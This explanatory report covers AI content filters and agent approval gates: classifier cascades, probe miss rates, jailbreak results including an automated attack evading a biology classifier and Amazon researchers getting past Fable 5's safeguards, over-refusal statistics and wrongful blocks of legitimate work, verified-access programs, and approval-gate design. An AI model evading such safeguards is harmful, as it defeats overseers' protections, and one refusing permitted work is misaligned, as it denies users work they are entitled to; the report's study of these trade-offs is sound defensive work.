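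| System | Relative cost | Serious failures found | Failures per million attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

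The evidence that cost fell is much stronger than the evidence that failures fell. At the oldest system's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 serious failures. If attempts are independent, there would be one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The red-teamers, people hired or rewarded for attacking the system, also had different questions and rewards in each round.

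### What a cascade costs

In a cascade, every exchange pays for the cheap check, and only some pay for the expensive one:

average cost = first-stage cost + share escalated × second-stage cost

In Anthropic's cascade of two classifiers, the first checked every exchange and escalated about 10% to the second, which was better. The first used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second. If the second used 1 unit per exchange, the cascade averaged 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, less than half the compute needed to run the second on everything. The first stage accounted for more than three-quarters of that average, so escalating fewer exchanges would have saved little. Escalating only 5% would have lowered the average to 0.38.

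Using a linear probe as the first stage saved much more compute, because the probe itself uses almost none. It escalated about 5.5% of traffic, which brought average compute to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure. Nearly all of that compute goes to the escalated traffic, so halving the share escalated would roughly halve the total.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the total extra computing for Claude Opus 4 is roughly 1%. This is consistent with the table, since 3.5% of the 2025 system's 23.7% overhead is about 0.8%.

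This saving means that more harm is missed, because the second stage never examines what the first lets through. If the first stage catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the cascade catches 93%. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold, which is acceptable because its false alarms lead to a second check rather than a refusal. In Anthropic's month of measurements, only about one in 110 escalated exchanges ended in a refusal.

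When the probe escalates an exchange, the system continues to use its score:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is 0.75, so a high probe score can outweigh a negative classifier score. In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the combination caught more attacks than either did alone. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the classifier agreed less than two classifiers did, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes.

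### What the refusal figures and the red-teaming show

Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% figure is how much a filter for chemical weapons increased refusals over an unguarded model in 5,000 sampled conversations. The 0.05% figure is the share of all queries that a newer filter, which also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, flagged in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

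The table gives a fairer comparison. Anthropic's rebuilt version of the older design refused 0.073% of live traffic. The new system refuses about a third less than that, though slightly more than the two intermediate systems. Its gain over the 2025 design is therefore mostly in cost.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one serious failure, which took 30 hours to discover, and no universal jailbreak. The bounty programme for the preceding cascade also found no universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for that cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort.

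Anthropic's filters did much worse in a later test. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that one automated attack evaded the company's latest deployed biology classifier on 92–100% of harmful prompts, depending on which of three Claude models it targeted. The models lost less than 5% of their ability under this attack. The test used only 25 prompts, but a result this close to 100% is hard to attribute to chance. Bounty programmes measure how well a filter withstands people working mostly by hand, not a well-resourced attacker with automated tools.

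### Probes at Google and Reflection AI

Google DeepMind has built probes that check only the prompt for requests to help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to classify the same prompts.

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts wrongly flagged** | | |
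| Ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Security questions that resemble attacks | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long coding requests | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | |
| Short, direct requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Requests that escalate over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Publicly known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Newly written disguises | 42.5% | 20.7% |

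The probe detects familiar attacks well but often misses attacks disguised in new ways. Flash misses fewer of the disguised attacks but raises twice as many false alarms on security questions, so neither is reliable enough to use alone.

A simpler linear probe, which averaged its scores over the whole prompt, missed 99% of attacks inside very long prompts. A harmful question of 100 tokens is one part in 9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt, so it barely changes the average. The probe in the table instead takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. Training on long prompts also worked, but was 22 times as expensive.

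Unlike Anthropic's cascade, Google's has two thresholds. It allows a prompt with a very low probe score, flags one with a very high score and sends only those in between to Gemini. One such cascade made fewer weighted errors than Gemini Flash alone, though the margins of error overlap, and it cost about a fiftieth as much to run.

In choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the miss rate. Because harmless prompts are far more numerous than harmful ones, this weighting still counts each missed attack as much worse than each false alarm. If one prompt in 100,000 is harmful, a missed attack counts as about 10,000 times worse.

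Reflection AI's probe, from November 2026, is designed for agents. It keeps a running memory of the session, so a command can score differently depending on what came before. Its developers also labelled separate passages of each session, whereas Anthropic labels whole exchanges. This lets the score fall again after the model refuses a harmful request, so the refusal reaches the user.

In tests on long agent sessions, Alfano and colleagues found that the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a general language model used as a text filter, caught 72.7%. The developers had set both to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate sample. The comparison favours the probe because it had trained on more than a million passages labelled by the same method as the test, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt per passage.

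The probe's advantage was much smaller on single requests outside a session. It caught 78.7% and wrongly flagged 5.7%, compared with 75.5% and 2.9% for Kimi K3. When the developers allowed fewer false alarms, the text filters did better overall.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Reflection AI's model. The probe reduced the share of attempts that succeeded undetected from 8.27% to 0.56%, but at least one successful attack still went undetected for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks. The attacker had never faced the probe, so these figures do not show how well the probe would work against someone trying to evade it.

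### Purpose and divided requests

A filter classifies text, but harmful and legitimate requests can use the same text. In one of Reflection AI's simulated sessions, a user presents the destruction of billing records as a routine step in shutting down a system. The probe raised an alarm and Kimi K3 did not. The developers labelled the request harmful, but an administrator who really was retiring a server could send nearly the same commands. To tell the two apart, the operator needs to know who the user is and who owns the server.

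Security questions are much harder to filter than ordinary ones. Google's probe wrongly flagged them almost ten times as often as ordinary coding requests. A stricter threshold would stop more attackers but also more network defenders, so some companies offer looser filters to verified professionals.

Better classifiers also can't solve the problem of users dividing a harmful project into harmless requests. Participants in Anthropic's 2025 tests tried this approach. Within one conversation, a filter with enough memory may detect where the questions are leading, though Google's probe missed three times as many attacks that developed over several turns as short, direct ones. If the user spreads the questions over separate conversations or accounts, the filter can classify each one correctly and still let the whole project through.

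## What filters cost legitimate users

An operator can count its filter's blocks automatically, but someone has to judge which were mistakes. The published figures also vary with whose requests they cover and what counts as a refusal.

### Measuring wrongful blocks

The most direct measure is the share of real traffic that a filter blocks, which Anthropic found to be 0.05% for its weapons filter. This share reflects what people ask, but it leaves out people who have stopped asking. If biologists move to another company after a few refusals, the block rate falls even though the filter is no better.

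The block rate per request also understates how often blocks interrupt long tasks. If a filter blocks 0.05% of exchanges and blocks are independent, an agent task of 100 exchanges has about a 5% chance of being blocked at least once.

Some announcements give only relative changes. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions by cybersecurity safeguards per session of Claude Code, its coding agent, than with Fable 5. Without the starting rate, outsiders cannot calculate how many remain. Part of the drop came because Anthropic began to let Fable search for software vulnerabilities, which permitted some requests that the filter had correctly blocked under the old rules.

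Researchers instead collect harmless requests that look harmful, such as the question about killing a process, and count how many a model refuses. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran several of these test sets on six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models themselves refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of prompts on XSTest, an older set, and between 15.2% and 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer and deliberately difficult one. These ranges don't estimate the refusal rate in ordinary use, because the prompts are designed to provoke mistakes.

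A test that counts only the model's written refusals can also miss what the filter blocks. On OR-Bench-Hard, another set of harmless prompts, Anthropic's classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused a further 6.2%. Such a test would have missed almost three-quarters of the total. Retraining the model to refuse less would not change how many prompts the classifier blocks.

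Tests also differ in how they score partial answers. According to *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026), FalseReject counts a safe partial answer as a success, while XSTest counts a partial refusal as an error. A model that gives only part of the answer to 10% of harmless prompts, answers the rest fully and never helps with a harmful one would get a perfect score on FalseReject but an error rate of 5.6% on XSTest, where 250 of the 450 prompts are harmless. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) used a stricter rule than FalseReject, requiring its human graders to record a refusal whenever an answer seemed helpful but withheld the core information.

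A test with only harmless prompts can't rank models properly, because a model that answers everything gets a perfect score. *RefusalBench* (2026) therefore tested 19 models on 141 biology research prompts and 15 dangerous prompts that a model should refuse. Suppose one model refuses 10% of the research prompts and all 15 dangerous ones, while another refuses 5% of the research prompts and six of the dangerous ones. The second refuses less legitimate research, but it also helps with nine dangerous requests. A program scored the answers to the dangerous prompts by searching the first 600 characters for refusal phrases, so an answer that began helpfully but left out the crucial step would probably have counted as help.

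Users have complained about filters wrongly blocking real work. Helton (2026) describes one case in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. He asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in the new settings for git hooks, scripts that run automatically during version control, and it refused, citing restrictions on cyber content. yurukusa (2026), a developer who collects such complaints, advises users to ask for a refund of the tokens they lose to a wrongful block and the restart that follows.

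Such posts can't establish a rate, because they don't count the requests that went through or the people who gave up without posting. Users also can't complain about a limit they don't know about. Fortune (2026) reported that when Fable 5 launched, Anthropic restricted help with developing advanced language models without telling the users affected. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It later apologised and decided to make the restrictions visible, but warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

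### Who gets blocked

Suppose an operator blocks 500 of a million requests, or 0.05%. Suppose also that people in one profession, such as computer security, send 1% of the requests but receive half the blocks.

| | Requests | Blocks | Block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security workers | 10,000 | 250 | 2.5% |
| Everyone else | 990,000 | 250 | 0.025% |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05% |

A security worker's request is about 100 times as likely to be blocked as anyone else's. If blocks are independent, the chance of at least one in an agent task of 100 exchanges is 92% for the security worker and 2.5% for other users. In practice, blocks cluster because a task about malware stays about malware, so some tasks would have many blocks and others none.

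The overall block rate can also fall without helping the people who are blocked most. If the operator halved the blocks for everyone except security workers, the overall rate would fall by a quarter, to 0.0375%.

The split in this example is an assumption, but real ones can be more extreme. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biologist's block rate at work was close to 100%, whatever the average for all users. The restrictions on AI development affected few requests overall, but if all of those requests came from people who send 0.1% of the traffic, the restrictions would have affected 30% of those people's requests.

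The August 2026 update to the biology filter also helped some users much more than others. Anthropic expected it to interrupt far fewer questions about lab results, symptoms or school biology, and to allow more help for doctors and nurses with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, so the 85% cut did little for people with the most specialised questions.

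### Alternatives to a flat refusal

The operator can shorten the list of forbidden content. Anthropic did this when it allowed Fable 5.1 to search for vulnerabilities, while still diverting requests to do penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission), write exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) or look for flaws in compiled programs. This helps programmers find and fix bugs. It is less useful to testers who have to prove that a bug is dangerous, and it helps attackers find bugs as much as it helps programmers.

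A partial answer withholds only the risky part. A model could explain how a toxin affects the body and how doctors treat poisoning, but leave out how to purify the toxin. This works when the user doesn't need the missing part. A chemist whose job is to purify the toxin gets nothing useful, so some graders count such an answer as a refusal.

Developers can also reduce the model's own refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* found that models answered more of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones when their safety training gave the reasons for refusing a request but left out the refusal statement. This training doesn't change what a separate filter blocks.

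A filter can warn the user that a request looks risky and then let it through. The warning can help someone who is about to mix two cleaning products without knowing the danger, but a malicious user will ignore it. Warnings are therefore suitable only where letting a malicious request through would do little harm.

Anthropic's main alternative is to pass the flagged request to a weaker model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Flagged cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.2 normally go to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Companies that use the API have to set up this handover themselves.

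Since Fable and Mythos share one model, the difference between their test scores roughly indicates how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Anthropic reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. On a related test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The loss can be much larger on individual tasks. In OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task in which the safeguards intervened.

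When a filter hands a question from Fable to the weaker Opus 5, a student asking how vaccines work loses little, but a researcher who chose Fable because weaker models had already failed loses the whole benefit. Users also need to be told about the switch, or they may mistake the weaker model's answer for the best available. However, a visible switch also shows attackers where the filter's boundary lies.

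### Access for verified professionals

If the operator knows who is asking and why, it can loosen a filter for that person without loosening it for everyone. Anthropic did this on a small scale in May 2025, when it manually vetted some users and gave them models without the new classifiers' restrictions. By late 2026 it had a formal system for computer security, which its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) divides into three tiers.

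| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking of vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

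All three tiers include Mythos 5.2. An individual needs a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its business registration and confirms that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and replaces its API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys, even in the lowest tier. Replacing keys matters because a thief who stole a verified account's key would also get its looser filter.

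Red Team applicants also need background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence of their work. For a testing firm, one recent public credit for finding a vulnerability can be enough evidence. A smaller firm without such a credit or an accreditation needs a registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic reviews every Specialized application together with the US government.

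Some activity is forbidden in every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic. Fintable (2026) published a letter in which Anthropic told an applicant that it would continue to block ransomware development, whatever the applicant's status. Anthropic also pointed the applicant to a form for reporting wrongful blocks, since approved users can still be blocked from permitted work. Some of these blocks happen because, on most products, approval has no effect until an administrator assigns the access to the right people.

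The program also has delays and restrictions. In December 2026, Red Team reviews were taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. Approval covers only an organisation's own systems, so a firm that tests its clients' systems needs a second approval. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers prompt the model with these looser filters. If a Red Team or Specialized organisation using the API exceeds its user limit, which counts every administrator, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Members without an exemption must also let Anthropic retain their data, which may rule out firms with strict duties of confidentiality.

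OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. OpenAI later added higher tiers for people who gave more proof that they worked in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. TestingCatalog reported that the expansion would cover thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. With the expansion, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests and can help analyse compiled software without the source code.

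OpenAI may ask applicants about their security capabilities and planned defensive work. It allows only internal use, on systems that the customer owns or has explicit permission to test. Customers who do not let OpenAI retain their data may face extra restrictions, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. Under the contract, if someone uses the approved credentials in breach of the terms and harms a third party, the customer generally has to cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limit on the customer's liability does not apply. A large bank can probably bear that risk more easily than a two-person testing firm.

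Biologists waited longer for broader access. In August 2026, Anthropic was still limiting academic researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models and had only just enrolled the first participants in a program for life scientists. It had also offered possible exemptions to some rare-disease projects that its filters might block. By November, it had expanded the life-science program.

Verification helps only the people who pass it. Suppose half the security workers in the example above join a program that cuts their block rate by 90%. Their rate falls from 2.5% to 0.25%, but the other half still face 2.5%. That second group probably includes many students and amateurs, who may have no employer or track record to show. OpenAI does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse, because a real professional can abuse the access or lose control of the account.

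### Are the blocks worth their cost?

Critics object that these filters obstruct the people who protect computers and treat disease. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers when Anthropic launched Fable 5 and diverted questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Defensive and harmful work often need the same knowledge. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic parts of snake venom, and makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they are vaccinating against. If a blocked user switches to a model with weaker filters, the first company loses a customer without making anyone safer.

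Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a safety margin, a band of requests that the company blocks even though it considers them probably harmless. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past the filter, so with a wide margin they reach harmless material instead of the content the filter is meant to block. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It argues that a narrower biology filter would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months.

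One incident supports the critics in cybersecurity. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to the model. Anthropic then found that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also reproduce the exploit, so an attacker could easily get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, accepting more false alarms for users doing routine coding and debugging.

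The AI laboratories have a stronger case for filtering in biology. Anthropic's assessments found that Fable 5 could give malicious actors capabilities that they could not find elsewhere. If that is right, they could not fully replace what the filter withholds by switching to another model, and a single harmful request that the filter missed could contribute to a catastrophe.

An ordinary wrongful block costs little by comparison. Suppose that 495 of the 500 blocks in the example are mistakes, and that each wastes ten minutes of a professional's time at $100 an hour. The total is $8,250, or $1,650 for each of the five harmful requests stopped. That is a low price if even one of the five could have led to a serious attack. But the average may again be misleading, because one block that delays an urgent security patch could cost more than all the others combined.

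Better data could settle much of the dispute. Independent experts could judge a random sample of blocked and permitted requests and report the results by profession, to show how often the filter is wrong and for whom. Operators could also record whether blocked users rephrase the request, accept the weaker model's answer or give up, and survey those who leave. To measure the benefit of blocking, researchers could put the blocked requests to freely available models and have specialists grade the answers. If those answers were as useful to an attacker as the filtered model's would have been, the case for blocking that kind of request would be weak.

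An operator could use the waiting list for verified access to measure how much filters hinder defenders. It could admit qualified applicants in random order and compare how many vulnerabilities the early and late groups fix while the late group waits. The comparison would show how much defensive work is lost for a given safety margin, but not the probability of a catastrophe.

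## How an approval gate for write actions works

When a filter cannot distinguish a legitimate command from a harmful one, an approval gate can send the command to someone who knows the circumstances. Reviewers have limited time and attention, so a good gate approves or blocks most actions by rule and sends reviewers only a few.

### Allow, ask or deny

The operator sorts the agent's possible actions into three groups. The gate runs allowed actions immediately, always refuses denied ones and asks a reviewer about the rest. The sorting depends on whether anyone can undo the action, how much it affects, whether it reaches outside the user's own systems, whether it spends money or exposes private data, and whether the user asked for it. A shop might sort ten actions of its customer-service agent like this:

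| Action | Main reason | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer's order | Changes nothing | Allow |
| Add a note to the customer's file | Easy to undo | Allow |
| Email a tracking link to the customer's registered address | The customer asked, and the link reveals little | Allow |
| Refund $20 for a late parcel | Small loss | Allow |
| Refund $400 for a missing parcel | Larger loss, hard to recover | Ask an employee |
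| Send an order to an address new to the account | A thief may control the account | Ask an employee |
| Cancel an order that looks like a duplicate | The customer did not ask | Ask the customer |
| Email 5,000 customers about a delay | Affects many people, and nobody can recall it | Ask an employee |
| Send a customer's order history to an outside address | Exposes private data | Deny |
| Delete the customer database | Affects everyone and may be permanent | Deny |

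The right reviewer is usually someone who would bear the loss. A customer can confirm the cancellation of their own order, but a dishonest customer would approve every refund, so an employee must decide on refunds. This agent never needs the two denied actions, and asking about them would only give a tired employee the chance to approve one by mistake.

Operators usually sort actions by rules about a tool's name or arguments. With LangChain's framework, the shop could hold only refunds above $100 for approval. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* gives the example of a support agent that needs approval for any email with "refund" in the subject line. This condition is weak because the agent writes the subject line, and the same email titled "Your money back" would go out without review. Amounts and recipients make better conditions because the agent can't change them without changing what the action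 does.

Rules can conflict. A $400 refund to a long-standing customer might match one rule that allows refunds to such customers and another that holds refunds above $100 for approval. The system in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) applies the matching approval rule with the highest priority, so a shop using it would have to rank the two. In Claude Code, rules that deny an action apply in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts.

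A sandbox reduces how often coding agents need approval. OpenAI (2026) says its own Codex agents work freely inside a sandbox and generally need approval to go beyond it. Rules exempt common harmless commands, such as listing proposed code changes. Codex can reach expected websites, cannot reach blocked ones and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that automatically allowing sandboxed actions cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%.

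### From the proposed call to the action

Suppose the agent proposes a $400 refund and a rule holds it for approval. The software pauses the run and saves its state, including the proposed call and the agent's place in the task. OpenAI's version can store this state in a file or database and reload it later, so no program has to keep running while the shop waits for an employee's decision. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the agent is told that the call is pending and can meanwhile work on something else or tell the customer about the delay.

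The employee should see the exact arguments, here the order, the amount and the card that will receive the money. The agent's summary is a poor substitute, because an agent that has misunderstood the order will probably also misdescribe it. The arguments may not be enough, since they don't show whether the parcel is missing. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that operators define in advance what evidence a reviewer must see for each type of action, and keep a copy of what the reviewer saw. For a refund, the evidence could include the delivery record and the customer's earlier refunds. Wang and colleagues found that the default prompts in ChatGPT Actions and the agent Manus give almost no context.

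The employee can approve or refuse the call. LangChain also lets reviewers edit it, for instance to lower the refund to $300, but warns that large edits can lead the model to reconsider and call the tool again.

The gate then ties the reviewer's decision to the call under review. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the approval record includes a hash of the exact item the reviewer approved. A separate program, the adapter, holds the password or key needed to carry out the action. Before acting, it checks that the approval matches the item and that the review followed the rules in force when the process began.

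The gate works only if the agent does not have the key, because an agent with the key could pay the refund directly. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically leave the user's own credentials where the agent can access them.

The adapter also has to avoid paying twice. If the payment service's reply gets lost, the adapter can't detect whether the payment went through, and a retry could repeat it. The adapter therefore attaches an idempotency key, a label that stays the same on every retry. A service that supports such keys pays only once per key. If the employee refuses, the adapter pays nothing, and the agent receives the refusal, ideally with a reason to pass on to the customer.

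### When something changes during the wait

If the arguments change after approval, the approval should lapse. An agent that changes a refund from $400 to $4,000 needs a new approval, and the gate detects the change by comparing hashes of the arguments. But a call's effect can change even when its arguments don't. If a reviewer approves running cleanup.sh and someone then edits the script, the command stays the same, so the gate has to hash the script's contents as well as its name.

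If the reviewer doesn't answer, the action should not run. In LangChain's mode for reviewing calls one at a time, an unanswered call stays pending. Cloudflare offers one kind of approval that can wait for months and another that lapses at a set time. A refund may be able to wait several days, but a request to restart a server should expire within minutes because the reason for the restart may have passed. The operator may also update the agent during a long wait. OpenAI suggests storing a version number with the paused task so that compatible software can resume it.

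Circumstances can also change after approval, even if the request doesn't. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that gets approval to mark an invoice as paid before the company puts the vendor on a blocklist. The paper's system, EffectMatch, ties each approval to the current state of the task, an expiry time and a single use. It checks the state again just before acting, so the blocklisting voids the approval. A retry or a competing program can't use the approval a second time, even after a crash.

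EffectMatch also checks what the action did. Marking the invoice as paid might set off a database trigger, an automatic rule that sends a notification nobody approved. The system makes the changes provisionally, compares them with the approved ones and undoes them if they differ. Zhang and colleagues report that in tests on 206 business tasks, it let every correct run through and stopped every incorrect change they tried. This works for databases that can hold changes before making them final. A payment to another company can't be held this way, so if its outcome is unclear, EffectMatch halts the work that depends on it.

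### Lost approvals and ignored refusals

Common agent software doesn't always follow the reviewer's answer. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 simulated retail cases each, once with the action approved and once with it refused. The models carried out none of the refused actions and completed the approved work in 293 of 300 cases. In most of the other seven, the models asked for confirmation again.

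The software around the models did worse. After a pause, the framework CrewAI failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions, although it carried out none of the refused ones. The failures came from particular arrangements of parallel steps, and the runs reused the same 42 cases, so the 50% failure rate does not estimate how often approvals fail in ordinary use. Google's framework carried out only one of two approved cancellations when the reviewer's approvals arrived in a combined reply, but carried out both when they arrived separately.

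In tests of the framework Agno, a reviewer at a simulated bank approved a transfer on condition that the account kept a minimum reserve. Another payment then reduced the balance, but Agno still made the transfer in all four cases.

Deng and colleagues also examined public workflows for n8n, a tool that links programs into automatic sequences. Four of the 59 workflows they could compare carried out the action after the reviewer clicked Reject. Three never checked which answer the reviewer had given. The fourth followed its path for rejections, but that path recorded the item as approved. All four would have passed a test that checked only whether an approval step existed.

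LangChain documents a similar risk in its own framework, which re-checks whether an action needs approval when the agent resumes. Suppose a shop requires approval for refunds outside office hours. The agent requests one overnight, and an employee refuses it at nine the next morning. Because the shop is now open, the refund no longer needs approval and goes through despite the refusal. To prevent this, the rule should use the time of the original request. Operators should also test both approval and refusal on every gate and check the bank balance or database afterwards, because the approval screen can show the right answer while the software does something else.

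### A call, a plan, a session or two reviewers

One approval can cover a single call or many. Suppose the shop wants its agent to refund 60 customers $30 each for a faulty lamp. If the employee approves each call separately, every prompt shows one customer and one amount, but there are 60 of them, and the employee may stop reading long before the end. Wang and colleagues give a similar example in which one request to reorganise a program's login code produces dozens of prompts.

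The employee could instead approve a plan. If the plan lists all 60 customers and amounts, and the gate checks each refund against the list, one prompt gives nearly the same protection as 60. If the plan is only "refund affected customers", the agent decides who was affected. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the files and proposes changes, and edits normally stay blocked until the user approves. The user can then choose to review each edit or leave the review to a separate model. The coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code, so the user can notice if the two differ.

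Approving a category of action for a session also takes one prompt. Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action until the session ends. If the employee allows all refunds up to $30, the agent can finish the job without interruption, but it can also refund a 61st customer who never bought the lamp. Such permissions accumulate, and Wang and colleagues found only two systems with any way to narrow permissions that users had already widened.

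Approval by two people suits rare actions with large consequences, such as deleting a customer database when a shop closes. If each reviewer independently catches 90% of harmful actions, together they catch 99%; if each catches 14%, together they catch 26%. The gain is smaller when both see the same misleading evidence or the second reviewer relies on the first. Two-person approval protects better against a dishonest employee or a stolen account, if the gate requires two different accounts and doesn't count the person who requested the action. It also takes twice the staff time and delays urgent work. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave approval by several people out of their design.

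### When a prompt is worth the interruption

The operator can estimate whether asking is worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it is, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *k* the cost of interrupting. Running the action without review costs *p* × *L* on average. Asking first costs *p* × *L* × (1 − *c*) + *k*, because the reviewer misses some harmful actions. The gate should therefore ask when

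*p* × *L* × *c* > *k*

Suppose an action has a 0.001 chance of causing a $10,000 loss, so the expected loss is $10. Asking a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions to approve it saves $9 on average, while asking one who catches 14% saves $1.40. If answering takes two minutes of an employee's time at $60 an hour, each request costs $2, so only the first reviewer is worth asking.

That doesn't make the action safe to run without review. With the weaker reviewer, $8.60 of the expected loss would remain even if the gate required approval. The shop would do better to deny the action or reduce the possible loss, for instance by capping the amount.

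Operators rarely know *p*, the chance of harm, but they can calculate the value above which asking for approval is worthwhile. With the better reviewer and a $2 interruption, that value is about 1 in 4,500 for a possible $10,000 loss.

The cost *k* should include the delay, any harmless actions that the reviewer wrongly refuses, and the effect on other prompts. Suppose a reviewer gets ten important prompts a day, each with the $10 expected loss above. If a stream of trivial prompts lowers the reviewer's catch rate from 90% to 80%, the shop loses an extra $10 a day on those ten.

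### How often users should check multi-step work

The rule treats each action separately, but an early mistake in a long task can spoil everything that follows. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied how often an agent should pause for the user to check its work. They first watched eight people use agents. When the result was wrong, people usually reviewed the steps from the beginning, found the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

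The researchers turned this pattern into a model of the time a task takes. If the user has verified the work up to one step and will next check at a later one, the expected time to finish is:

time to check + (chance that all steps since the last check are right × time for the remaining work) + (for each step where the first error could be, the chance that it is there × the time to find it, correct it, redo the affected steps and finish)

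More frequent checks take more of the user's time but leave fewer steps to search and redo after an error. In a 12-step task with ten seconds per step, an error at step 2 leads to 110 seconds of repeated work if the user finds it at the end, but only 30 seconds if the user checks after step 4. A program works backwards from the last step to find the schedule of checks with the lowest expected time.

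Zhou and colleagues tested the schedules with 48 people from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps. In the model, the agent's assumed chance of getting each step right was 87.5% to 93%. Each person did every type of task twice, once with checks along the way and once with a check only at the end. The two versions had similar content and an error in the same position.

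The intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%). Time fell by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but rose by 4.5% when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks. Participants spent more time on checks in total, though each check took 38% less time because it covered fewer steps.

The measured saving is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, because all of these paired runs contained an error. At the accuracy the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have no errors, and extra checks would only slow those down. Agents have also improved. If an agent gets 99% of steps right, it completes a ten-step task 90% of the time without help, so intermediate checks save much less.

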